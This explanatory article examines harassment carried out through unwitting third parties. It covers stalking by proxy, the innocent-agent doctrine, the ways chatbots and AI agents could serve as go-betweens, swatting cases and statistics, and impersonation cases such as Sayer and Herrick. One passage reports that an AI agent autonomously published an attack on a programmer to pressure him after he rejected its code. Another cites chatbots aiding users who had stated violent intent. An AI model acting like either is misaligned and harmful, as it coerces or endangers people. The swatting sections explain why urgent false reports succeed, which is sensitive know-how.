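# How AI systems can be used to harass people through third parties

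## What is harassment through third parties, and where can an AI system fit in?

Harassment through third parties is harassment in which the harasser gets someone else to do the part that reaches the victim. The third party may be a police force, a delivery driver, an employer, a relative or a stranger from the internet, and usually doesn't know the purpose of what they are asked to do. Stalking researchers had a name for the practice by 2000, about two decades before chatbots such as ChatGPT came into wide use. AI systems add a new kind of go-between, software that can hold a conversation, write a letter, look up a fact and, increasingly, send messages and place orders without a person operating it.

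In a hypothetical case, Daniel wants to frighten Maria, a former coworker. He posts an online ad in her name offering a free dining table and includes her address. Paul, who needs a table, drives over at nine in the evening and knocks. Maria has no table to give away and has never heard of Paul. Over the next week, eleven more people knock.

| | Knows | Intends | Does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel | There is no table, and Maria did not place the advertisement | To frighten Maria | Writes the advertisement and stays away |
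| Paul | Only what the advertisement told him | To collect a table | Drives to the house and knocks |
| Maria | Strangers keep coming, but not who sends them | To be left alone | Opens the door, then stops opening it |

Paul's act frightens Maria, and it is harassment because of Daniel's intention. Daniel is the harasser because he sets the harassment in motion and knows its purpose. Maria is the target. Paul is a third party because his action reaches her. He is also an unwitting instrument because he helps cause the harm without the information that would reveal its purpose.

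Researchers call this stalking by proxy. Mullen, Pathé and Purcell (2000), in *Stalking by proxy*, use the term for any stalking that other people carry out on the stalker's behalf, and they report that most of these helpers are unwitting. The helpers believe the stalker's explanation or, like a delivery firm, see only an ordinary order. Friends and relatives sometimes help because they mistake the stalker for the victim. *What is stalking?*, a guide from the Auckland Women's Centre in New Zealand, adds that stalkers use strangers and even children. The term also covers helpers who know what they are doing, including some who accept bribes, but they are ordinary accomplices, and the puzzle about Paul does not arise with them.

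In direct harassment, which is simpler, Daniel himself phones Maria at night or waits outside her office. In open incitement, he posts her name and asks his followers to make her life miserable. Unlike Paul, the followers who respond know that they are harassing someone and choose to do it. Some cases are harder to classify. Suppose Daniel falsely tells his followers that Maria poisons dogs, and they bombard her with abuse. They know they are attacking her, but Daniel has deceived them about the reason. "Unwitting" seems too kind a word for them, though calling them a willing mob ignores his lie. They are probably best described as unwitting only about the accusation.

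Using proxies makes harassment harder to escape and to prove. *Relentless, not Romantic* (Thorburn and Jury, 2019) reports a survey of 712 people in New Zealand whose partners or former partners had stalked them. Many of the individual acts looked innocuous and became frightening only as they accumulated. Respondents typically began by trying to placate or avoid the stalker, but safety remained hard to achieve for people stalked by proxy or online. Maria, for example, can avoid Daniel but not everyone in town who might want a table. Respondents who went to the police struggled to produce enough evidence because so much of the pattern was subtle.

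Targets can also mistake uninvolved people for proxies. Mullen and colleagues describe victims who wrongly believed that their stalker had recruited telephone company staff, mechanics or council workers. Some of these beliefs were delusions, and others came from distress. A suspicion that somebody sent the man at the door therefore needs supporting evidence, such as the advertisement or messages that brought him there.

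### The innocent agent

Criminal courts dealt with people like Paul long before the internet. The Australian Attorney-General's Department's *Innocent agency*, part of a guide for legal practitioners, describes the English case of *Michael*, from 1840. A mother who wanted her baby dead gave the baby's nurse a vial of poison and called it medicine. The nurse did not use it, but her five-year-old son found the vial and gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder, although she had never asked the boy for anything, because his act counted as hers. He was an innocent agent, a person who carries out the physical part of a crime without the guilty state of mind.

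An instigator who acts through an innocent agent is the perpetrator of the crime. As Williams (1992) points out in *Innocent Agency and Causation*, the instigator is not an accessory. An accessory helps with another person's crime, and the innocent agent has committed none.

The US Congress wrote the same idea into a statute. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Accomplices, Aiding and Abetting, and the Like* (2020), the federal rule on aiding and abetting requires two guilty parties, a main offender and a helper who knows about the offence and wants it to succeed. A companion rule requires only one guilty party and covers anyone who "willfully causes" another person to do the criminal act. In one case the report cites, a government clerk had produced a fraudulent driving licence, and the appeals court found that it didn't matter whether the clerk was in on the scheme or "merely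 an innocent pawn". The prosecution must still show that the defendant meant to cause the act and had whatever intent the underlying crime requires.

Knocking on a door to ask about a table is not a crime, and it would not be one if Daniel did it himself, once. Attributing Paul's act to Daniel is therefore not enough for a prosecutor, who must also count Daniel's lie. Both versions of the doctrine allow for that. The Attorney-General's Department gives the example of someone who posts a fraudulent order for goods and sends a dupe to collect them, where the offence consists of the deceit plus the collecting. American courts likewise ask whether the two people's actions together amount to an offence. Each of the twelve strangers knocked only once, so only Daniel acted twelve times, and stalking laws are generally about that kind of repetition.

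One limit of the doctrine matters when the person being manipulated is a police officer. Under the Australian code, a private person who manipulates a public official cannot be guilty, under this doctrine, of an offence that only officials can commit.

### What "unwitting" means for software

A program could take over part of Paul's role, or part of Daniel's. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, starts from the fact that AI systems have no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute one. Where an offence requires knowledge, only the relevant person's knowledge counts. *Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on tracing culpability in AI systems, makes a similar point about American criminal law, under which an AI system cannot satisfy a requirement of a guilty mind. Legal writers have considered such cases since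 at least 2010, when Hallevy's *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* proposed three models of liability, including one called "perpetration-via-another".

Much of the current worry is about harms for which no one can be held responsible. The Law Commission imagines a company whose AI system learns to send investors false statements. No employee has read them, so it is hard to show that anyone knew of them. Daniel, by contrast, knows exactly what he is doing. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) calls the case of a user who deliberately directs an AI system to commit a crime "straightforward for legal purposes". Daniel might argue that the system did something he never asked for, in which case his responsibility would depend on how far it departed from his instructions.

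Paul may be the person more exposed to injustice. *Operational Agency* warns that when an automated system is involved, liability can shift to the nearest human, regardless of how much control that person had. After a fatal incident in 2018 with an Uber self-driving test car, prosecutors declined to charge the company and charged the safety driver. In Maria's case, the nearest human is Paul, who came to her door about the table.

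A chatbot is an unwitting instrument if the text it received did not contain the facts that would reveal the user's purpose. The term does not imply that the chatbot has a mind. If Daniel asks a chatbot to word a friendly advertisement for a free table, his request can match, word for word, the one Maria would send if she had a table to give away. If he adds that he wants to teach her a lesson, he has revealed his purpose, and the chatbot is no longer unwitting, whatever it does next. A chatbot can also stop being unwitting later in the process. For example, one that has been answering enquiries as Maria might receive a message from Paul saying that the woman at the house was in tears and had never heard of any table.

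### Persona chatbots and AI agents

A persona chatbot is a chatbot that a user has set up to speak as a particular character or person. This generally takes no programming. The user writes a name and a description in ordinary prose, and the service gives that description to the language model as instructions for every conversation, along with the company's own instructions. The model produces replies that fit the character. Krook describes AI agents as working within a nested set of instructions from two or more parties, and persona chatbots work the same way.

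When a service lets other people talk to the persona, they see its replies but may not see its description. The person who wrote the character and the person chatting with it can be strangers. The model receives text from both, but their text may not show whether "Maria" is invented, the user herself, or a real woman who doesn't know the persona exists.

An AI agent can act as well as answer, because its operator has connected it to tools such as a web browser, an email account or a means of payment. In Krook's example, a chatbot can name the best train from Paris to London, while an agent can buy the ticket. In the Law Commission's example of arranging a holiday, the agent breaks the goal into parts (choose a place, find a room, stay within the budget), then carries them out with little or no human input. With a chatbot, a harasser such as Daniel still has to copy the text, post it and answer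 the replies. An agent could in principle post and reply for him.

Agents can also hire people. Krook describes RentAHuman, a platform where AI agents post physical errands for human workers. One listing from February 2026 asked somebody to meet a man called David at the door of a Barcelona club, at a set time, with a cold Pepsi. The errand was harmless, but a worker could not tell from the listing whether David had asked for the drink or knew a stranger was coming. Krook worries more that an agent could split a crime into errands that are each legal, such as renting storage space or buying tickets to a match, so that every worker is an innocent agent. This scenario is hypothetical, and some users have called RentAHuman a scam, but the platform does show that AI agents now have a way to hire strangers.

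### Four places for an AI system

An AI system can enter Daniel's scheme at four points: it can pose as the target when speaking to third parties, write material that goes to them, make or trigger a report to the authorities, or supply facts such as an address. The evidence for these uses is uneven, and documented cases are easily confused with inferences. A documented case has a court record or a comparable source that identifies an AI system and what it did. An inference starts from the fact that people have long done a task by hand and software can now do it, and concludes that somebody could use software for it. Such an inference may be sound, but it is not evidence that anyone has done so.

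An AI system can speak as the target, and this is the role with a documented case. For example, Paul writes to ask whether a table is still available, and a chatbot posing as Maria, the target, answers him. Harassers have long done this without AI. The National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, describes cyberstalkers who assume a victim's identity online and solicit responses from other people. James Florence, a Massachusetts man, used chatbots to impersonate a professor he was stalking. *Incident 916*, the entry on his case in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI harms, lists the main cause as human and the act as intentional. A machine assigned those labels, so they are weak evidence by themselves, but they are consistent with the chatbots being a tool he used.

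Written material includes the advertisement, a complaint to Maria's manager, or a worried letter to her sister. Proxy stalkers need a plausible story for the helper, and language models are good at writing plausible prose. It is hard to prove that a model was used because a letter seldom shows who or what wrote it. A documented case will therefore usually depend on a confession or on the chat logs, which Krook notes can serve as evidence.

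One episode falls just outside the definition. In February 2026 a programmer reported that an AI agent had written and published an attack on him after he rejected its code, apparently to shame him into accepting it. The article was real and its readers were third parties. But on Krook's account the agent acted autonomously, so there was no harasser in the sense used for Daniel, meaning a person who knew the attack's purpose and set it in motion.

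A false report to the authorities does the most damage in the least time. People already do this through swatting, which means making a false emergency report that sends armed police to a target's location. In Wichita, Kansas, in 2017, an officer responding to such a call shot dead a man who had nothing to do with the quarrel behind it. An AI system could make a false report itself, through a synthetic voice or an online form. It could also trigger one indirectly if a harasser planted a fake threat where an automated monitor would pick it up and pass it on. The Wichita death is evidence of how dangerous false reports are, but any claim that an AI system made or triggered a particular report needs its own proof.

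The last position is the least visible because a system that supplies an address has no contact with the third party. Daniel needs Maria's address before he can send anyone to her house. If he asks an assistant with web search, he may word his question just as an old friend would before mailing her a birthday card. Publishing the address without her consent would be doxxing, but using it privately in an advertisement would harm her just as much. The nearest test that Krook reports is from the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN. Their researchers posed as people planning violent attacks, made their violent intentions apparent, and then asked ten chatbots about places to strike and weapons to use. Eight of the ten helped in more than half of their responses. Daniel, however, has no reason to reveal his intentions.

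## How do swatters get armed police sent to an innocent address?

Swatters report a killing or a hostage-taking at an exact address, and the police have to go there before anyone can check the story. The case with the fullest public record is the Wichita shooting of 28 December 2017, in which Andrew Finch, a 28-year-old father of two, died on his own porch.

### The Wichita case

Casey Viner, 18, from Ohio, and Shane Gaskill, 19, from Wichita, fell out while playing the online game Call of Duty as teammates. According to a summary of the indictment by Krebs on Security, a news site about computer crime, they were arguing over a $1.50 wager. In revenge, Viner asked Tyler Barriss, a 25-year-old in Los Angeles, to swat Gaskill. Barriss had boasted of swatting hundreds of schools and dozens of homes. Both Viner and Barriss knew that any emergency Barriss reported would be invented.

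Viner gave Barriss an address that he had got from Gaskill, and it was out of date. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Charges Filed In Deadly Wichita Swatting Case*, which announced the indictment in May 2018, states that Gaskill knew this but Viner did not. Gaskill had also noticed Barriss following him online. He dared Barriss to go ahead and kept giving him the old address, which Barriss believed was current. Gaskill was therefore the only one of the three who knew both that a hoax might be coming and that it would send police to the wrong house. He may not have believed that Barriss would really do it.

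Barriss called the Wichita police from California and also spoke to the county's emergency dispatcher. He posed as a man inside the house who had shot his father, was holding his mother and little brother at gunpoint, and was thinking of burning it down and killing himself. The police believed they were going to a shooting and a hostage-taking, and Finch did not know that anyone had made a report.

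Officers surrounded the house. Finch stepped onto the porch, and they told him to put up his hands. He dropped them unexpectedly, and an officer shot him, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Sentenced In Deadly Wichita Swatting Case*. Police said the officer had seen Finch move a hand toward his waistband and thought he was reaching for a gun, Fortune (2019) reported.

Viner was the harasser and Gaskill the target. Barriss was a knowing accomplice, and the police were both the third party and the unwitting instrument. Finch fits none of these roles. Nobody in the quarrel wished him harm, and he died because he lived at the address.

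After the shooting, the three men discussed deleting their messages. Viner admitted in his plea that he reset his phone to destroy the evidence, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Ohio Gamer Pleads Guilty In Swatting that Caused a Death* (2019). This is why the charges include obstruction of justice.

| | Charges in the indictment | Guilty pleas | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barriss | False report, cyberstalking, interstate threats, threats of fire, wire fraud, conspiracy | False report resulting in death, cyberstalking, conspiracy | 20 years, March 2019 (also covering 48 counts from other hoaxes) |
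| Viner | Wire fraud, conspiracy to make a false report, obstruction, conspiracy to obstruct | Conspiracy, obstruction | 15 months and $2,500 restitution, September 2019 |
| Gaskill | Obstruction, conspiracy to obstruct, wire fraud | Wire fraud | 18 months, September 2022 |

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Ohio Gamer Sentenced In Deadly Swatting Case* (2019) records that the court sent Viner to prison, although prosecutors and defence lawyers had both recommended two years' probation. Gaskill at first had a deal that could have let him avoid a conviction, because prosecutors thought his part in the swatting was smaller than the others', a spokesman told KMUW (2019), a public radio station in Wichita. He broke the terms, TribLive reported, and prosecutors revived the case in September 2021. Gaskill, the intended target of the swatting, received a sentence three months longer than that of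 Viner, who had asked for it, according to the Associated Press' *Wichita man sentenced in ‘swatting’ case that led to death*.

Soon after the death, when a friend pointed out that Viner had not made the call himself, he replied, according to the indictment that KMUW quotes, "I asked him to do it in the first place." The conspiracy charge rests on the same reasoning. Barriss's offence was the false report, and Finch's death raised the maximum penalty to life in prison. Prosecutors therefore did not have to treat the officer as an innocent agent whose shot counted as Barriss's own act.

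The local district attorney decided in April 2018 not to charge the officer (Krebs on Security, 2019), and Finch's family sued the city.

### Why the report worked

Barriss claimed that people were about to die, and emergency services deal with such claims first. In *‘I just shot my mom’*, the discourse researchers Plumb and Visonà examine how callers create urgency in 15 swatting calls. They report that callers mentioned vulnerable victims and threatened further violence, both of which exploit the rules police use to decide where to send officers. The sample is small, but Barriss's story fits the description closely, since he said that a mother and a young boy were in danger and that worse would follow.

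Barriss also gave an exact address. It was the wrong one for his purpose, but that made no difference to the police, who needed to know where to go and had no reason to ask who Gaskill was. Barriss did not need to know anything about the people in the house, because his lie would have brought officers to almost any home in Wichita.

The police can't wait for proof that a call is real. Daniel Flannery, who studies violence prevention, told PolitiFact that most deaths and injuries in a real attack occur within the first three to eight minutes, so it isn't feasible to check every call before responding in force (Tuquero, 2025, *Villanova University was targeted by 'swatting'*). Dispatchers can learn the warning signs of a hoax, but people could die if they wrongly dismiss a real call. Even when dispatchers in Los Angeles spot these signs, the police still have to send some officers (Ozebek,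 2026, *SoCal police see surge in swatting calls targeting schools, celebrities, hospitals*).

This explains why officers went to Finch's house, but not why one of them shot him. Most swatting ends with a broken door or a fright, according to *Nouvelles technologies et cyberharcèlement* (Estano, 2019). *Death by SWAT* (Lamb, 2020) puts much of the blame for Finch's death on policing. The nearest patrol officers responded instead of a specialist team, and they had no training for hostage situations. Barriss stayed on the line with dispatchers for more than 16 minutes after officers arrived, yet nobody tried to confirm that he was in the house. The officer shot Finch about ten seconds after seeing him.

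Lamb gets some of the case wrong, including his belief that Gaskill chose the address at random, so these details need some caution. The errors don't affect his general point that although a swatter can choose the address and the story, what happens at the door depends heavily on the officers. Brian Krebs, the journalist behind Krebs on Security, who was swatted in 2013, welcomed Barriss's sentence and also called for more police training in restraint.

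### Serial callers and organised groups

Barriss made many calls besides the one in Wichita. His guilty pleas included 46 counts from a California case for false reports of bombs and other dangers at schools, universities, shopping malls and television stations across the United States and in Canada. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Teenager Sentenced to 48 Months in Prison for Nationwide Swatting Spree*, another Californian, Alan Filion, made more than 375 swatting and threat calls before he turned 18. He was sentenced to four years in prison.

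Filion had links to a group that treated swatting as a shared pastime. Its founder, Thomasz Szabo, ran online chat groups from Romania and encouraged his followers to copy his hoaxes. Between 24 December 2023 and early January 2024, members made false reports about a long list of American officials. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Romanian Citizen Pleads Guilty to ‘Swatting’ Numerous Members of Congress* counts at least:

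- 25 members of Congress or their relatives
- 6 current or former senior officials of the executive branch
- 13 current or former senior federal law enforcement officials
- 27 current or former state officials or their relatives
- 4 religious institutions

One member told Szabo that he had done more than 25 swattings that day and had wasted over $500,000 of taxpayers' money in two days. The original indictment listed 40 private victims and 61 official ones, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

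Szabo pleaded guilty to conspiracy and to making threats involving explosives. *Romanian man sentenced to prison for swatting spree* (Kunzelman, 2026) reports that a judge in Washington sentenced him to four years in April 2026, a little less than prosecutors had wanted. The case against his Serbian co-defendant was still open then. Szabo's two counts carried at most 15 years between them, while the false report that led to Finch's death carried up to life, which helps explain why Szabo's sentence was so much shorter than Barriss's twenty years despite the number of people the group attacked.

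In August 2025 callers began falsely reporting gunmen on university campuses. At Villanova University in Pennsylvania, the alert interrupted a mass for new students. Callers had targeted more than 40 universities by 15 September, according to Just Security's *Swatting Attacks and Nihilistic Violent Extremism* (2025). A group called Purgatory took credit for many of the calls and let other members listen live to some of them. It also sells swatting for about $20 a time, so a customer doesn't have to know someone like Barriss, as Viner did.

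Purgatory's claims of responsibility are weak evidence because the group wants notoriety. Court records are more reliable but cover less. Three men connected with the group pleaded guilty over an earlier run of hoaxes in 2024, including false reports about an airport and a high school. For the university calls, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Charges Announced Against Member of Online Cybercriminal Group “Purgatory”* reported a case in April 2026 against one juvenile, whom it describes as a self-identified member. Prosecutors allege that the juvenile picked the institutions at random and had no tie to any of them.

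If they are right, the caller wanted the police response itself and could have chosen any large campus, so nobody at those universities was a target in the way Gaskill was.

In August 2026 the FBI said that swatters, who traditionally targeted private individuals they disliked, had shifted toward schools, government buildings, religious institutions, transport, hospitals and other public places. It described recent incidents as part of a larger coordinated effort to hit many places at once. Some completed prosecutions fit that account. For example, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Oregon Man Sentenced to 60 Months for Swatting and Bomb Threats Scheme*, Domagoj Patkovic received five years for hoax bomb threats against historically Jewish hospitals in and around New York, one of which locked down and evacuated some patients and staff.

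The FBI's notice contains no figures, though, and a survey of emergency call centres described in the Public Safety Threat Alliance's *Public Safety Threat Report* (2026) found that private homes were still the most frequent target. Both accounts could be true, because institutions may make up a growing share of incidents without being the majority. The FBI also probably sees more of the large campaigns that cross state lines than of the single calls about somebody's house.

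### How often it happens

Nobody knows how many swattings take place in the United States each year. Several sources give a figure of 400, but for different years. Estano gives it for 2013. ASU Now's *When fake 911 calls lead to real danger* (2018) gives it for 2017 and attributes it to the FBI. The ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism and other hatred, cites a former FBI agent's estimate of 400 for 2011, rising to more than 1,000 by 2019. It seems more likely that writers kept repeating one early estimate than that swatting held steady for six years.

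The FBI set up a national reporting database in 2023 but has not put the data online, Tuquero found. Counts of school incidents come from private trackers, and they disagree:

| Source of the count | Period | Swatting incidents at schools |
|---|---|---|
| K-12 School Shooting Database | January 2023 to June 2024 | 853 |
| Educator's School Safety Network | School year 2022–23 | 446 |
| Educator's School Safety Network | School year 2023–24 | 158 |

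The periods overlap only partly, and the network compiles its figures from news reports, so it misses incidents that journalists did not cover. Its figures fell by nearly two thirds in a year. The network attributes this to fewer hoaxes and gives increased prosecution as one reason, but the fall could also reflect editors losing interest in them. The Public Safety Threat Alliance gives "more than 850" for the 2023–24 school year, which looks like the database's 18-month total assigned to a shorter period.

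The best recent source is a survey the alliance conducted with APCO International, an association of emergency communications staff, from December 2025 to January 2026. Of the 766 respondents, 641 reported at least one swatting incident in the previous year, 65 reported none, and 60 could not say because their centres had no way to track them. Of those reporting incidents, 473 had one to five, 100 had six to ten, and 68 had more than ten.

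Counting each response as the lowest number in its band gives a minimum of 1,821 incidents, well above the estimate for 2019. That total assumes that each response came from a different centre and that no two centres counted the same incident. Participation was voluntary, and centres that had dealt with a swatting had more reason to reply, so the 84 per cent that reported one is not a reliable national figure.

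Agencies have no common definition of swatting, and better surveys would not solve that problem. Many agencies log it as a "false alarm" or as misuse of emergency lines, and no national system requires them to report it. Local figures also lack a common definition. Ozebek reports that the Los Angeles police recorded at least 59 false emergencies in 2025, while the county sheriff's figure, 72 in six months, is the number of incident reports that contain the word "swatting".

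### Motives and injuries

Estano searched academic databases for research on swatters and found very little in English and nothing in French, so he worked from three cases that had reached the courts or the press. One was the Wichita case. In another, three teenagers were responsible for a false hostage report that sent 300 police to a Paris church in 2016, and one of them boasted online about the helicopters and the news coverage. Estano suggests that swatters want revenge, enjoy watching fear and seek the approval of an online audience. He draws part of this from studies of internet trolls and warns against generalising from so few cases.

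Other writers list similar motives. In *Swatting*, Romaniuk and Lorenzo name revenge, amusement, boredom and initiation into hacker groups. Lamb stresses performance, since a swatter who interrupts a live video stream takes over the victim's audience. He also names punishment, and quotes a gamer who thought swatting reminded people that sitting behind a computer did not make them "untouchable". Money can also be a motive. In 2020, callers who wanted a Tennessee man's Twitter username reported a murder at his home to pressure him.

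People who swat politicians do not necessarily have a political motive. ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism, judged that there was too little evidence to say what motivated a series of swattings of American politicians. Szabo told his co-defendant to choose victims from both parties because "we are not on any side", and prosecutors argued that the group valued swatting as entertainment, since members could often watch the results. But court cases cover only the swatters police identify, and people who boast may be easier to catch. If so, the cases overstate how much swatters in general want an audience.

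It is easier to document individual injuries than to measure the total. The Tennessee man, who was 60, died of a heart attack after police arrived with guns drawn. Just Security reports that another swatting victim fired at the arriving officers, and a bulletproof vest saved one of them. Estano describes a French gamer who was livestreaming when police burst in and handcuffed him and his partner. He later had to move because his address had spread online.

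Estano also explains that a raid that physically injures nobody can still cause lasting trauma, because the victim faces a threat of death in their own home. He regards the officers as secondary victims because they have to live with having endangered an innocent person. In Wichita, Finch's niece, who lived with him and saw the shooting, killed herself about a year later, and Finch's mother connected the two deaths. These accounts show that serious harm happens but not how often, and nobody has followed a large group of victims over time.

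### The hoax offence and its gaps

The main federal law against swatting is section 1038 of the US criminal code. It covers "any conduct" intended to convey false or misleading information that others may reasonably believe and that indicates certain kinds of crime, so it is not limited to telephone calls. The maximum penalty is five years in prison, rising to 20 if someone suffers serious injury and to life if someone dies.

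The words "certain kinds" cause difficulty because the section relies on a list of federal offences, including those concerning explosives, firearms and terrorism. Murder in a private house is not on the list because it is ordinarily a state matter. The section therefore clearly covers a swatter who invents a bomb, but may not cover one who invents a family killing, even though both lies bring armed police to the door.

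Prosecutors often have to build a swatting case from other offences. Filion was convicted of making interstate threats, and Barriss's pleas included cyberstalking. The choice of offence affects the maximum sentence, so two people who do much the same thing can face quite different penalties. Just Security says that no statute allows a charge for swatting, but that is too strong, given Barriss's conviction for a false report resulting in death.

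Congress has tried to close the gap more than once. A bill that would have made swatting across state lines a specific federal crime failed in the years before 2018. Its successor, the U.S. Congress' *Preserving Safe Communities by Ending Swatting Act of 2025* (2025), would amend section 1038 to cover false information reasonably expected to cause an emergency response, according to WSMV's *A Tennessee congressman introduced a federal bill* (2026). It would also define "emergency response" and lengthen the list of offences, according to a summary by Congress.wiki. Supporters have drawn attention to the penalties, with Sen. Rick Scott's office's *Sen. Rick Scott Introduces Legislation to Crack Down on “Swatting” Crimes* (2024) highlighting the 20 years for serious injury in an earlier version. Section 1038 already has that maximum, so the change to the range of lies it covers is more useful.

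The House sponsor was still promoting the bill in May 2026, and PolicySoup's *Preserving Safe Communities by Ending Swatting Act of 2025* lists the Senate version as in committee. If the bill passes, the wider offence would give prosecutors a more straightforward charge, but it would do little to help police find the caller. Szabo was in Romania, and he was extradited ten months after his home was searched. A deputy police chief told Ozebek that many suspects in the Los Angeles cases are under 18 and come from all over the world.

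## How do impersonators get strangers to come to a victim's home?

In impersonation harassment, the harasser poses as the target so that other people contact, visit or abuse the target. Strangers, unlike police answering an emergency call, don't have to come, so the harasser must give them a reason. In the court cases, the reason is nearly always an invitation, usually to sex, that the harasser has written in the target's name.

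### Shawn Sayer and Jane Doe

Shawn Sayer and a woman the courts call Jane Doe dated in Maine from 2004 until she ended the relationship in January 2006. For more than two years he stalked her in person, turning up at shops and other places where he knew she would be. She gave up activities she loved to avoid him and obtained a protection order.

In *United States v. Sayer*, a federal appeals case in the First Circuit, Chief Judge Lynch (2014) writes that several men Doe had never met came to her house one day in October 2008. They told her they had met her online and were looking for sex. She later found an advertisement on the classifieds site Craigslist with directions to her home, a list of sexual acts, and photographs Sayer had taken while they were together.

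After men had kept coming for eight months, Doe changed her name and moved to her aunt's house in Louisiana in June 2009. She felt safe there for about two months. Then a stranger arrived and greeted her by her new name. Videos of her and Sayer had appeared on at least three pornography sites, several of which gave her name and her Louisiana address. The visitors frightened her aunt and cousin so much that she went back to Maine in November. By June 2010 as many as six men a night were coming to her home. The visits stopped only when state police arrested Sayer that July for violating the protection order.

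Police took a laptop from Sayer's home, and investigators found numerous fake profiles on it that used variations of Doe's name. In many instances, he had also chatted with men while posing as her and encouraged them to visit.

Doe had done most of what people advise stalking victims to do, and little of it helped. Her protection order against Sayer did not cover the men he sent. Moving at least a thousand miles away worked only until he learned her new address. A detective sometimes phoned to warn her not to go home because Sayer had arranged for a group of men to come that night. She told the sentencing court that she had once feared only Sayer and now feared "any man who came near me". According to a man who had shared a cell with Sayer, Doe also put up signs telling visitors that they had the wrong person. Sayer argued that the witness's criminal record and drug addiction made him unreliable,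 but a magistrate judge found him credible.

### The federal cyberstalking offence

Sayer pleaded guilty to one count of cyberstalking under section 2261A of the US criminal code. In the version that applied to him, the prosecution had to prove:

- an intent to kill, injure, harass, intimidate or cause substantial emotional distress
- a course of conduct, meaning two or more acts with a continuing purpose, carried out through the mail, an online service or another channel of interstate commerce
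- a result, which could be either substantial emotional distress or a reasonable fear of death or serious injury

The target also had to be in another state, so the charge against Sayer covered only July to November 2009, when Doe was in Louisiana. He had sent men to her home in Maine before and after those months. Congress dropped the requirement when it rewrote the section in 2013.

The offence suits harassment through third parties better than the doctrine of innocent agency does. Sayer's posts and chats were the course of conduct, and they caused fear by bringing strangers to the victim's door. A prosecutor therefore does not have to treat each visitor's knock as Sayer's own act, or show that knocking was a crime.

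Sayer reserved the right to appeal on constitutional grounds and argued that the First Amendment protected his online communications as speech. The appeals court disagreed because the amendment does not protect speech integral to a crime. That rule goes back to *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949), in which the Supreme Court upheld an order against otherwise lawful picketing because its sole purpose was to force a company into an illegal agreement. Lynch reasoned that Sayer's speech likewise served only to carry out his crime. Sayer did not claim that impersonating Doe was legal, and he admitted that enticing men to her home had put her in danger. Neither he nor the court could suggest a lawful purpose for what he wrote.

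The argument can look circular. If a statute makes it a crime to distress someone through repeated messages, any messages that break it are integral to a crime, and the exception could cover a good deal of harsh but legitimate speech. Sayer raised a version of this objection, arguing that the section was too broad for anyone to be convicted under it. His examples were a journalist confronting an interviewee about personal conduct and a jilted lover writing letters to annoy an ex. Lynch answered that neither would have the required intent, and that the journalist would not have acted repeatedly either.

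Sayer's one real example was *United States v. Cassidy*, a prosecution over anonymous online criticism of the leader of a Buddhist sect. Lynch easily distinguished it because Cassidy's posts were commentary on a public figure, while Sayer's were false invitations to a private woman's house. The ruling is therefore strong authority on impersonation, but it settles much less about someone who posts cruel opinions under their own name.

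The trial judge sentenced Sayer to 60 months, the maximum for the offence, although federal sentencing guidelines recommended 37 to 46. One reason he gave was that the guidelines did not account for Sayer's use of "anonymous third parties", which created extra danger because Doe had no idea how far they might go. The judge also cited the permanence of what Sayer had posted, his failure to stop after repeated dealings with the police, and his continuing obsession with Doe. The appeals court upheld the sentence.

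### Matthew Herrick and the dating apps

In late October 2016, Matthew Herrick was smoking on the front steps of his New York apartment building when a stranger greeted him as if they had an appointment. The man showed him a profile on Grindr, a dating app for gay and bisexual men, that used a photograph Herrick had posted on Instagram. Herrick said the account was not his. The stranger called him a liar and left, and a few minutes later another man rang the buzzer.

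Herrick's lawyer, Goldberg (2019), gives this account in *Herrick v. Grindr*, an article arguing for a change in the law. She writes that an ex-boyfriend created the profiles and that men soon came to Herrick's home and the restaurant where he worked. They had received messages telling them which buzzer to ring and what kind of sex Herrick supposedly wanted. Some had also read that he would resist as part of a fantasy. By February 2017, Herrick was alleging that some of the visitors had assaulted or threatened him, his friends and his coworkers (Leonard, *Grindr May Not Be Liable for Revenge Profiles*).

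Sources differ widely on how many men there were, partly because they count different things.

| Source | Period | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leonard, from a February 2017 ruling | From October 2016 to early 2017 | About 400 | Men responding to the profiles |
| Judge Caproni, from Herrick's amended complaint | October 2016 to March 2017 | About 1,100 | Users responding to the profiles |
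| Goldberg | 10 months | More than 1,400 | Men arriving at his home or job |

In *Herrick v. Grindr*, Judge Caproni (2018) took the figure of 1,100 from the complaint without deciding whether it was correct, because a judge considering whether to dismiss a case must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. All three figures come from Herrick's side, and the case ended before either party had to produce evidence.

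The totals could all have been reported honestly, since the harassment was still going on. But the 1,100 responders may include many who never turned up, while Goldberg's figure counts only arrivals. Her figure averages between four and five visitors a day, with a peak of 23. The record supports an estimate of about "several hundred men, and possibly more than a thousand".

The number of complaints to Grindr is also uncertain. Goldberg counts about 50 from Herrick and people acting for him, while the amended complaint alleges about 100. She writes that the company only sent an automatic acknowledgement. According to Reason (2019), however, Grindr blocked the offending profiles and the ex-boyfriend kept making new ones. These accounts may partly describe different periods. In January 2017, a state court ordered Grindr to disable the profiles. Broverman reported in The Advocate that a judge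 had forced the company to delete them, but that Herrick said the abuse continued.

The same man also impersonated Herrick on two smaller apps, Scruff and Jack'd. According to Goldberg, both banned the man, and Scruff replied to Herrick personally and took the fake accounts down. This suggests that a company could do something useful once it knew about the impersonation, but it does not show that Grindr could have ended the visits, because the man had already moved from one service to another.

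Herrick filed more than a dozen police complaints, and one officer suggested that he move. A family court ordered the ex-boyfriend to stay away, but like Doe's order, this didn't stop the visitors. Herrick then sued Grindr, and the courts dismissed the case largely under Section 230, the US law that generally shields online services from liability for content supplied by others.

### A company as the harasser

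Sayer was a rejected partner, and Herrick blamed a rejected partner for his harassment. But in August 2019, seven people on eBay's security team used some of the same methods against a couple most of them had never met. David and Ina Steiner published EcommerceBytes, a newsletter about online selling, from their home in Natick, Massachusetts. Senior eBay executives disliked its coverage of the company. In a sentencing memorandum on one of the seven, prosecutors quote the chief communications officer as writing "I want to see ashes" to Jim Baugh, the head of security (United States, 2021).

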